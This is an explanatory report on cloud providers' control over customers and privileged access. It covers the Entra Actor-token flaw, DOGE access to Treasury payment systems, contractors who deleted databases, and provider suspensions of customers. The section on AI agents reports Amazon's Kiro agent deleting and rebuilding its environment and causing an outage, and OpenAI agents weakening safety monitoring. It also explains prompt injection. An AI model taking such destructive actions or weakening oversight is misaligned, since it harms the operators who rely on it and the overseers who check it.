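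The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the ones that normally did so. The alert went off several times on 16 June. It had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was signing tokens with a Microsoft key.

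The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so when Microsoft told it on 23 June that it was a victim, the department couldn't check what the intruders had already done. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging but had not kept the earlier records. British victims had the same problem. The log would have been of little use to State without people to analyse it, and the board heard that few organisations did so in detail.

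Microsoft revoked the key in late June and corrected the flaw. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it published a post saying the likely explanation was that a signing system had crashed in 2021 and left the key in a snapshot of its memory, which the hackers reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a snapshot containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. When the board finished its review, the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

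The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It supported this by comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a token that has a valid signature but no matching record. AWS customers sign each request with a narrowly limited key, and Oracle requires a separate key pair for each customer. The board relied on the companies' own accounts of these systems, but these examples show that a provider doesn't have to trust a signature alone. Google's method can't protect outside services that only rely on the provider's login.

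### The 2025 flaw in Entra

Two years later the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way into other organisations' Entra tenants that didn't require a stolen key. In *One Token to rule them all*, he describes it as probably the most serious Entra vulnerability he will ever find.

The problem began with "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services use behind the scenes to act for users. Exchange, for example, can present one to another Microsoft service and name the user it is acting for. An older interface to the Entra directory accepted these tokens but didn't properly check which organisation's tenant they came from. Someone with a token from their own tenant could therefore pose as a user in another, including a Global Administrator, who has the highest level of access.

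A Global Administrator can create accounts, change permissions and give themselves rights over the organisation's servers and storage in Azure. An attacker using the flaw could therefore have gained all four powers over a tenant's cloud resources without touching the hypervisor or the building. Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants he was authorised to use. He thinks it would have worked on almost any tenant, except probably those in national clouds, which have their own signing keys.

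Customers had no setting that would have blocked the attack. Reading the directory would have left no record in the victim's logs, so an intruder who did only that would have been hard to find. Changing it would usually have left a record, but the change would have looked like a real administrator's work unless the victim knew which odd detail to look for. Microsoft told Mollema that its internal records showed no abuse, but outsiders can't check this.

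Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August the company also stopped customers' applications from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. Customers didn't have to install anything, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*. Microsoft's central control exposed many organisations to one mistake, but it also let the company fix that mistake for all of them.

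Microsoft has made signing keys harder to steal since 2023. By April 2025 it had moved the keys for consumer and business accounts into specially protected hardware and software and automated their replacement, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft reported that by November 2025 about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra tokens ran on confidential computing. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which covers its wider security programme, says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

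Better protection for keys would not have prevented the 2025 flaw, because the old interface accepted a genuine Microsoft token in the wrong place. Reducing that risk requires limiting what Microsoft's own services can do with customers' data. Six days before Mollema reported the flaw, Kannan (2025), in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*, reported that more than 200 Microsoft engineers had removed over 1,000 cases in which one application could access customer content held by another without proof that a user was involved. Mollema pointed out that Microsoft hadn't said how many services still used Actor tokens.

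## Misuse by staff, contractors and officials who have access

Staff, contractors and officials already have working accounts, whereas the hackers who read State Department email in 2023 had to forge credentials to get past a login system. The risk of misuse grows when an organisation gives people more access than they need for their job, fails to check how they use it, or leaves it in place after the job ends.

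### DOGE staff and the US Treasury's payment systems

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Its stated aim was to modernise the government's technology and make it more efficient. The order required agency heads to give DOGE's central office full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. By the end of the month, the Treasury had set up an account for a DOGE employee on the systems that pay most of the government's bills.

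The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of Treasury that runs these systems, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 financial year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). That was more than 88% of all federal payments.

Suppose the US Agency for International Development (USAID) owed money to an American contractor. One USAID employee would enter the payment in the bureau's Secure Payment System, and a second, the certifying officer, would check and approve it. The approved payment would go in a batch to a second system, the Payment Automation Manager, which validates payments, screens them for some kinds of error and groups them. The bureau would then send a payment file to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to transfer the money electronically. A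 third Treasury system, the Central Accounting Reporting System, would collect the records for the government's accounts.

USAID decides whom to pay and how much, and two of its staff must approve each payment. They do this through an application, so someone who can edit the application's database might be able to change an amount without involving either of them. Treasury authenticates each approval before it pays, which could catch such a change. Someone at Treasury who can hold back a batch of payments could stop one that USAID had properly approved.

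Most of the public evidence about DOGE's access comes from *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an April audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. It covers two DOGE employees at Treasury, whom it calls A and B, between 20 January and 11 April 2025. GAO describes its findings on what they could access as preliminary.

Employee B could view, copy and print data in all three systems on the contractor's route. B could also read the source code of the first two, and of a fourth system that recipients use to draw grants.

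On 31 January, the bureau also gave B's account the right to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System, including payment amounts. Officials called this a mistake, and staff corrected it the next day. The request had switched between "read-only" and "read/write" several times before a manager approved it, and the administrator granted read/write because that was the last entry. Officials said B received working login details only on 5 February, when the account was already read-only. GAO examined the logs and found no evidence that B had changed anything.

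Less is known about employee A, who had no account but could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show particular data. The logs did not link these "over the shoulder" sessions to A, so the bureau couldn't give GAO a full list of the systems A had seen.

The clearest breach of the rules was an email that B sent to two DOGE employees at another agency on 30 January, without approval or proper encryption. It included a spreadsheet of USAID payments that named more than 350 people and the amounts they had received. A had asked a bureau employee for the spreadsheet and forwarded it to B. The file had a password, but B had put it in the same email.

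The bureau had set its leak-detection software to look mainly for data leaving the government, so the software let the email through. Officials found the email only when they examined B's laptop after B had left. They rated the disclosure low risk because the file contained no addresses or Social Security numbers. B sent the email the day before the bureau granted access to the first two payment systems, so tighter limits on that access would not have prevented the disclosure.

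GAO also assessed 14 standard security controls for the bureau's handling of B, and found that the bureau had fully implemented five of them:

| Control area | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting and removing access | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Protecting systems from unauthorised changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping data confidential | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
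| Total | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The bureau did worst at deciding who should have access. Treasury had classed B's job as one in which a person could do "inestimable damage" to national security. But B had only an interim clearance, based on a fingerprint check and a questionnaire rather than the full background investigation required for a final clearance. B never completed the security training, because new staff had 60 days to do it and B resigned after 16.

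Security officials also wrongly assumed that B had signed the bureau's IT rules, because B had a bureau laptop and employees normally have to sign before they get one. The bureau removed B's access on 6 February, the day B resigned, but nobody held an exit interview or went over B's continuing duty to protect the data.

### The administration's case and the inspector general's audit

Officials told GAO that the DOGE team wanted to find efficiencies in the payment process and help agencies identify foreign aid payments that a new executive order might affect. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 4 February, the Treasury Department (2025) described the work as a review to improve the integrity of payments. It said staff working with Tom Krause, a technology executive it had hired for the review, would have read-only access, much as auditors do. It added that the review was not causing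 Treasury to suspend or reject any agency's payment instructions.

Three days later, Senator Ron Wyden (2025) cited news reports that the read-only claim was misleading. According to GAO's chronology, the claim was accurate for B's account on the day of the letter but would have been wrong on 31 January, and Treasury did not mention the error. The New Hampshire congressional delegation cited a CNN report that Krause had tried to use Treasury to shut off payments to USAID and been refused. If that is right, the team's aims went beyond reviewing the system, but GAO's April audit did not report any such attempt.

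More than a dozen Democratic state attorneys general sued. On 21 February, Judge Jeannette Vargas barred Treasury from giving DOGE staff access to payment systems that held personal or confidential financial information. Courthouse News reported her concern about a "rushed and ad hoc process". In April the court allowed access under specific conditions, and in May it modified the order again. The government appealed in July 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*.

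The inspector general, Treasury's internal watchdog, reached a milder conclusion than GAO in June 2026. It judged the bureau's controls generally adequate, though with weaknesses, and found no evidence of fraud. Its auditors reviewed 20 users who gained or lost access between October 2024 and February 2025, and found that staff had followed the relevant procedures for 19 of them. The exception was a Treasury employee who had not signed the rules, was mistakenly given editing rights and sent an unencrypted email, details that match GAO's account of B.

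These findings are compatible because GAO looked closely at one unusual user, while the inspector general looked at how the bureau treated users in general. Bureau officials told the inspector general that the employee had not gone through the normal process for new staff. That process seems to have worked reasonably well for people who went through it, but the bureau gave this employee access anyway.

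The auditors differed over the editing rights granted by mistake. GAO recommended a new check that the access granted matches the access approved. The inspector general did not treat the error as a finding, because staff had corrected it and employee B had never used the rights. GAO's approach seems sounder, because for about a day the main thing stopping B from editing payment data was that nobody had yet issued the login details.

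The inspector general also found a weakness unrelated to DOGE. Agencies use a form to appoint the officials who can authorise payments, and the bureau had accepted 31 of the 66 forms tested even though they were incomplete. Some lacked the official's signature or the date of required training. This matters because someone with authority to approve payments can misdirect money without altering a database.

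The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no clear position on the others. It argued, for example, that its exit procedures did not apply to B, who worked for Treasury rather than the bureau. The bureau's managers accepted the aims of all nine of the inspector general's recommendations and said they had already carried out some of them. But GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in late September, reported that the bureau had not implemented GAO's April recommendations.

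That report also covers six other agencies. Four said their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not give GAO enough information to establish how much access the teams had. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer GAO's questions about which systems DOGE staff could use.

So far, the evidence from Treasury shows careless control of access more clearly than deliberate abuse. B broke the rules on sending data, but no public evidence shows that either employee altered or stopped a payment. The evidence is stronger for B, whose account left logs, than for A. GAO plans a second report on Treasury covering the period after April 2025.

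### The contractors who deleted 96 databases

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a software company in Washington that served more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. Court papers do not name the company, but The Record reports that Bloomberg identified it as Opexus.

Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes including conspiring to get into a government computer without permission, and a court sentenced them to prison. The company hired Muneeb in 2023 and Sohaib in 2024. It fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering Sohaib's conviction, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges*.

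The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that the company then disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 pm and that he failed to connect five minutes later, but that Muneeb's connection still worked. Prosecutors say that at 4:56 Muneeb opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from connecting to it or changing it, and gave the command to delete it. They say he deleted a live Department of Homeland Security database two minutes later, and at 4:59 asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases.

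By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of which held freedom-of-information records or sensitive investigative files. (According to the department's later press release, the deletions took several hours.) That evening he also copied about 1,800 files from his company laptop to a USB drive. The files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work.

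The company could have prevented the deletions by disabling both accounts before the meeting. But the brothers had misused their access while they still had jobs. On 1 February, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the commission. Sohaib looked it up in the commission's database and gave it to Muneeb in readable form. Someone then used it to get into the complainant's email.

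Prosecutors say that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, tried them on other websites and got into hundreds of email accounts. He allegedly used one victim's air miles to book a ticket. Disabling his account on time would not have protected the passwords he had already copied. To prevent that theft, the company would have had to limit which data its staff could read, or store the passwords in a form that nobody could turn back into the originals.

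Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison. Neither brother appears to have been sentenced by early December. The judge first set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September, and the department's case page lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December but does not say which brother it is for.

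An administrator can also shut out the people who would normally disable a rogue account. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes a former infrastructure engineer in New Jersey who deleted his employer's administrator accounts and reset hundreds of passwords. He then demanded 20 bitcoin to leave the company's servers alone. He was sentenced to 32 months in prison.

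### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

Microsoft had "digital escorts" log in to these systems on the engineers' behalf. The escorts were people in the United States with security clearances, and some worked for contractors. An engineer in China would explain what needed doing and supply the commands, and the escort would enter them. Employee A at Treasury also had somebody else at the keyboard, but A was asking to see data, while the engineers were supplying commands that could change a system.

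The safeguard depends on the escort understanding the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and one said they could not really tell whether the work was malicious. A clearance is evidence that an escort is trustworthy, but it does not help the escort recognise a harmful script. The system's logs might also record only a cleared American entering commands.

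Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements and its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems. This is consistent with ProPublica's account, which raised concerns about indirect access. Three days after the story appeared, Microsoft said it had changed its support arrangements so that no engineering teams in China would provide technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud services.

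In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern. He ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate investigation by the department's own experts. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft had submitted a security plan to the department earlier that year that mentioned escorted access but not that some of the engineers were in China. Officials who relied on that plan could therefore have approved the arrangement without knowing this.

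ProPublica's reporting showed that the engineers had an opportunity to do harm, but it did not identify any theft or sabotage by them. Moving the work out of China reduces the risk of pressure from the Chinese government, but an escort who can't understand the commands is a problem whichever country the engineer is in.

### AI agents with administrative rights

Some users with privileged access are now programs. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A company might ask an agent to find out why a server is slow and fix it. To do that, the agent needs its own account or the use of an engineer's, and the control plane accepts its commands just as it would accept an engineer's commands.

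The weaknesses in the human cases also apply to agents. Giving an agent all of an engineer's access rights is easier than working out which ones a task requires. An agent that borrows the engineer's account may appear in the logs under the engineer's name, much as employee A's requests appeared to come from the bureau's own staff. If nobody cancels the agent's credentials when the task ends, anyone who finds them can still use them.

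Speed makes mistakes harder to stop. Muneeb Akhter allegedly took almost an hour to delete 96 databases and had to ask an AI tool for help with some of the commands. An AI agent with the same access rights could issue all the commands itself, probably in much less time. It could do this without any grudge against the company if it misunderstood what its task required.

Outsiders can also gain access through agents. An agent reads emails, web pages and error messages, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use its access without stealing a password. People fall for deceptive messages too, but a company may run many copies of the same agent, and a message that works on one may work on the rest.

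An incident at Amazon shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's error from a failure to limit its access. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro asks for permission by default but that the engineer involved had broader access than expected. It also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region in China.

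Even if Amazon's explanation is correct, the agent had enough access to interrupt a customer service. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve destructive commands, and Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Such rules are only useful if the agent can't switch them off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

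## When a provider cuts off a customer

A cloud provider can stop a customer's work without cutting the power. Its contract normally allows it to suspend the service, and its staff can do that through the control plane.

Standard contracts let a provider suspend customers for reasons such as unpaid bills, security risks and breaches of its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. Google's standard cloud terms give a customer 24 hours to correct such a breach, except in emergencies. Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it must act at once, and AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice.

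The provider can choose how much to switch off. Blocking one user account locks out only that person. In Azure, a subscription groups servers, storage and other services for billing and permissions, and disabling it stops everything in the group. Suspending an organisation can take away its email, files and servers together.

Suspension doesn't normally erase a customer's data, but the customer may lose access to it. If the contract then ends, the customer has a limited time to copy the data. Microsoft's standard terms allow 90 days, after which Microsoft deletes what is left. AWS allows 30 days, but not if AWS ended the contract because of the customer's breach. Encrypting the data with a key the customer holds stops the provider from reading it, but doesn't give the customer a copy.

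No outside body automatically hears an appeal. A customer can argue with the provider and then sue, but standard contracts cap damages, often at about a year's fees. A customer that urgently needs its systems back therefore has to ask a court to order the provider to restore them.

Parler sued AWS in January 2021, after AWS suspended its account with about a day's notice for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days' notice. AWS replied that the 30 days applied to ending the contract, and it had only suspended the account. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler came back online in February with another host.

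### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Israel's military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. The customer was Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it store those of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

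The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the reporters couldn't tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for one in the archive. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

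Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. In May, after an investigation by the Associated Press (AP), it had announced that an internal review had found no evidence that the military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that this review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

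On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff emails. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That evidence contradicts the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, but does not independently confirm what the files contained. Smith acknowledged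 that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its promise to customers.

Microsoft therefore used its power to stop a service, but not its power to read the data. The company relied on its acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services, which it interprets as prohibiting mass surveillance of civilians. It reviewed the decision with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary does not mention any appeal to someone outside the company.

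The ministry kept most of what it bought from Microsoft, including software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft did not answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

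Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive by then. The Guardian's sources said the unit transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first story, and planned to put it on AWS. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reported that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing. The officials had an interest in playing down the effect, but their account fits the reported transfer. Microsoft ended its part in the project, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

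The affair did more lasting damage to Microsoft's business in Israel. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Globes also reported that defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Their contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale.

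Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. It promised closer checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how it applies its policies, and a new channel for employees' concerns. It also said it would change how it manages staff who hold security clearances in some countries outside the United States. According to sources cited in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), this mattered because the inquiry had looked at employees in Tel Aviv who felt torn between Microsoft and the Israeli military. Some who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft's published summary does not mention the staff departures.

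### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. A few months earlier the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred US companies from providing services to Khan. In May AP reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

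Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that from February onwards it had stayed in contact with the court over "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This statement and AP's report could both be true, because AP's report concerned only the loss of Khan's email account.

Microsoft's wording leaves out who disconnected him. An organisation's own administrators can block a user's account, so the court's staff could have done it, perhaps because they feared that Microsoft would otherwise have to do more. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft official, told a British parliamentary committee that the decision was the court's and "not Microsoft's". Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.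 Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft suspended the account and said the decision was made in consultation with the court.

Microsoft also told the newspaper that it had since changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025. This suggests that the company had some room to decide how to apply the sanctions.

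### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their Outlook email and to Teams, Microsoft's program for calls and messages.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from software it had fully paid for, without warning or consultation. It also argued that neither US nor Indian law required an American company to enforce EU sanctions against an Indian customer. Microsoft has subsidiaries in the EU that must obey those sanctions, but it did not publicly explain its legal reasoning. By 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services and said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running.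 Nayara withdrew its case, so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

Nayara lost its systems for about a week, although no court had found it had done anything wrong. Unit 8200, which Microsoft accused of breaking its rules, reportedly lost no data, partly because it had more warning. The Guardian's story and Microsoft's public review gave the unit seven weeks to prepare, while Nayara had at most four days after the EU's announcement. Advance notice protects customers that the provider has misjudged, but it also gives abusive customers time to move their data.

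### Whether a company should decide

The argument for letting providers refuse service is that other checks are weak. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) points out that courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, especially in wartime. Other government agencies are unlikely to second-guess a spy agency that says it is preventing attacks. Israel's spy agencies were under particular pressure to collect more intelligence after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. If nobody inside the state will stop an abusive programme, the company hosting it may be the only one that can.

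A company also has a say in what it helps customers do. Microsoft stopped providing Israel with some of the storage and AI, but did not order it to stop intercepting calls. A supplier can ordinarily withdraw services when a customer breaks the contract.

The argument against cutting off a government is that it can't easily replace the provider. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private providers, especially foreign ones, if companies often cut them off. He also asks where the refusals would end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not only to hosting it, the objection could extend to an intelligence officer's copy of Word or Windows. A hospital or tax office has even more reason to worry, since it may have no backup ready and the people it serves have no part in the dispute.

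Both sides can object to Microsoft's conduct in the Israeli case. The company acted only after journalists had exposed the project and employees had protested, so an equally abusive customer that attracted no attention might have kept its service. Globes reported that Microsoft also feared legal trouble in Europe, where the servers were. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, rights groups complained that Microsoft had not published the law firm's findings. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported that Israeli commentators worried about a wider boycott by technology companies.

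Berger wants companies to publish clear policies on what customers may do, and suggests that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in decisions to cut customers off. Clear policies would help customers on both sides of the argument. A federal veto would help Israel only while the US government was friendly to it, and would not have helped Khan, whom the US had sanctioned.

### Contracts that limit suspension

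A customer with enough bargaining power can try to settle whether the provider may cut it off before signing the contract. Israel appears to have done so in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract it awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. The parties kept the details secret, according to IsraelValley's *« Project Nimbus ». Google et Amazon ont signé un contrat de 1,2 milliard* (2026).

Israeli officials had considered the risk of a cut-off well before Microsoft's decision. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, +972 Magazine reported. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

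In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call described the terms of the Nimbus contract, using leaked Israeli finance ministry documents. According to their report, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict the Israeli government's use of their services, even if that use breaks their usual terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted it would face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract. The government may not use the services to break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

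The documents also described a secret signal. If a foreign court or agency obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to tell Israel, the company was supposed to pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code. For the United States, whose code is +1, it would pay 1,000 shekels.

Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. Google said it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern the contract. It has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. Amazon said it had a rigorous process for handling lawful orders for data and that it did not discuss its customers. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless.

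Google's statement does not rule out the reported ban on suspension. A policy can apply to a customer even if the provider has given up its right to suspend service over violations. Google would then have to complain, negotiate or sue. If Unit 8200 moved its archive to AWS under Nimbus terms, Amazon would have risked those penalties by repeating Microsoft's decision. But no public evidence establishes where the archive went or which contract covers it.

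Such a clause makes suspension expensive but not impossible. Google and Amazon still run the control plane, and either company might decide to pay the penalty rather than continue. The clause would also offer much less protection against a US government order, which Israel's contract can't overrule.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. If it lost, European partners could keep services running with a copy of its code stored in Switzerland, though they would also need access to the data centres and engineers who knew how to run the system. The promise does not limit Microsoft's right to enforce its own terms of service, so a European ministry that broke them could still lose its account.

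## What governments can order providers to do

Microsoft has promised to fight suspension orders in court, but a government might also order a provider to hand over data or to put the state's work ahead of other customers'. Separate laws govern these three kinds of order, and a provider can contest some much more easily than others.

A government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre because the machines are on its territory or because the company that controls them is based there. When a firm from one country runs a site in another, both governments can claim jurisdiction. US firms run the sites that account for almost half of the investment Richardson and colleagues counted outside the United States.

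### A French hospital's records at Microsoft

Suppose a French hospital keeps its patient records in Microsoft's data centres near Paris. French investigators can use French law to demand the records from Microsoft's French subsidiary. An American prosecutor can ask a US judge for a warrant and serve it on Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Staff there may be able to fetch the records over the network, without an American agent having to enter France or a French judge having to see the warrant.

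Until 2018, it was unclear whether US law allowed the government to order a provider to hand over data stored abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over a customer's email from its servers in Dublin, and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. A provider subject to US jurisdiction must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

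Under the US CLOUD Act, a warrant can cover any data a provider controls, wherever it is stored, so moving a hospital's records from Virginia to Paris doesn't take them out of reach. A French provider that does enough business in the United States may also be subject to the act. But the act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt data, so a warrant may produce nothing readable if only the hospital holds the key.

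Investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of files or messages, which requires a judge to find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the warrant. In 2017 the Justice Department advised prosecutors to seek an organisation's data from the organisation itself where practical, so a hospital that stores its data with Microsoft might receive the demand before Microsoft did.

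Microsoft could ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia had such agreements in force by 2025. France did not, so in the hospital's case Microsoft would have to rely on older legal principles under which a US judge weighs the American interest against the French one.

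A US order for personal data could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR recognises a foreign court's order to transfer such data only if the order rests on an international agreement, though it allows transfers on other legal grounds. If Microsoft complied without a valid ground, it could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, but if it refused, a US judge could hold it in contempt.

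Other governments claim similar powers. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to produce customer data held in France, Britain and Australia. French officials warned the company that sending the data directly would break French law. An Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025, and OVHcloud asked a higher court to review it. Since August 2026, EU rules have also allowed judicial authorities in one member state to order a provider serving the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored.

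### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves intelligence agencies and involves much less review of individual cases. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly certify what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect, for up to a year at a time. A special court, which normally sits in secret, reviews these certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling their data.

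The court doesn't approve individual targets. They must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States, but the government doesn't have to suspect them of a crime. It had about 292,000 targets in 2024, according to the director's office.

A provider that receives a directive can ask the special court to change it or set it aside, and can appeal. Yahoo fought orders under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The provider can't tell the customer about the directive, so the customer can't ask it to object.

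In 2024 Congress widened Section 702 to cover many service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported that the change followed a ruling that a data centre operator fell outside the old definition. A colocation firm might therefore receive a directive even though it runs no email service. The firm could give the government physical access to equipment or cables, but not the keys to a customer's encrypted data. The 2024 law extended Section 702 to April 2026, but certifications the court has already approved can remain valid for their full term even if Section 702 expires.

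### Microsoft's testimony in Paris

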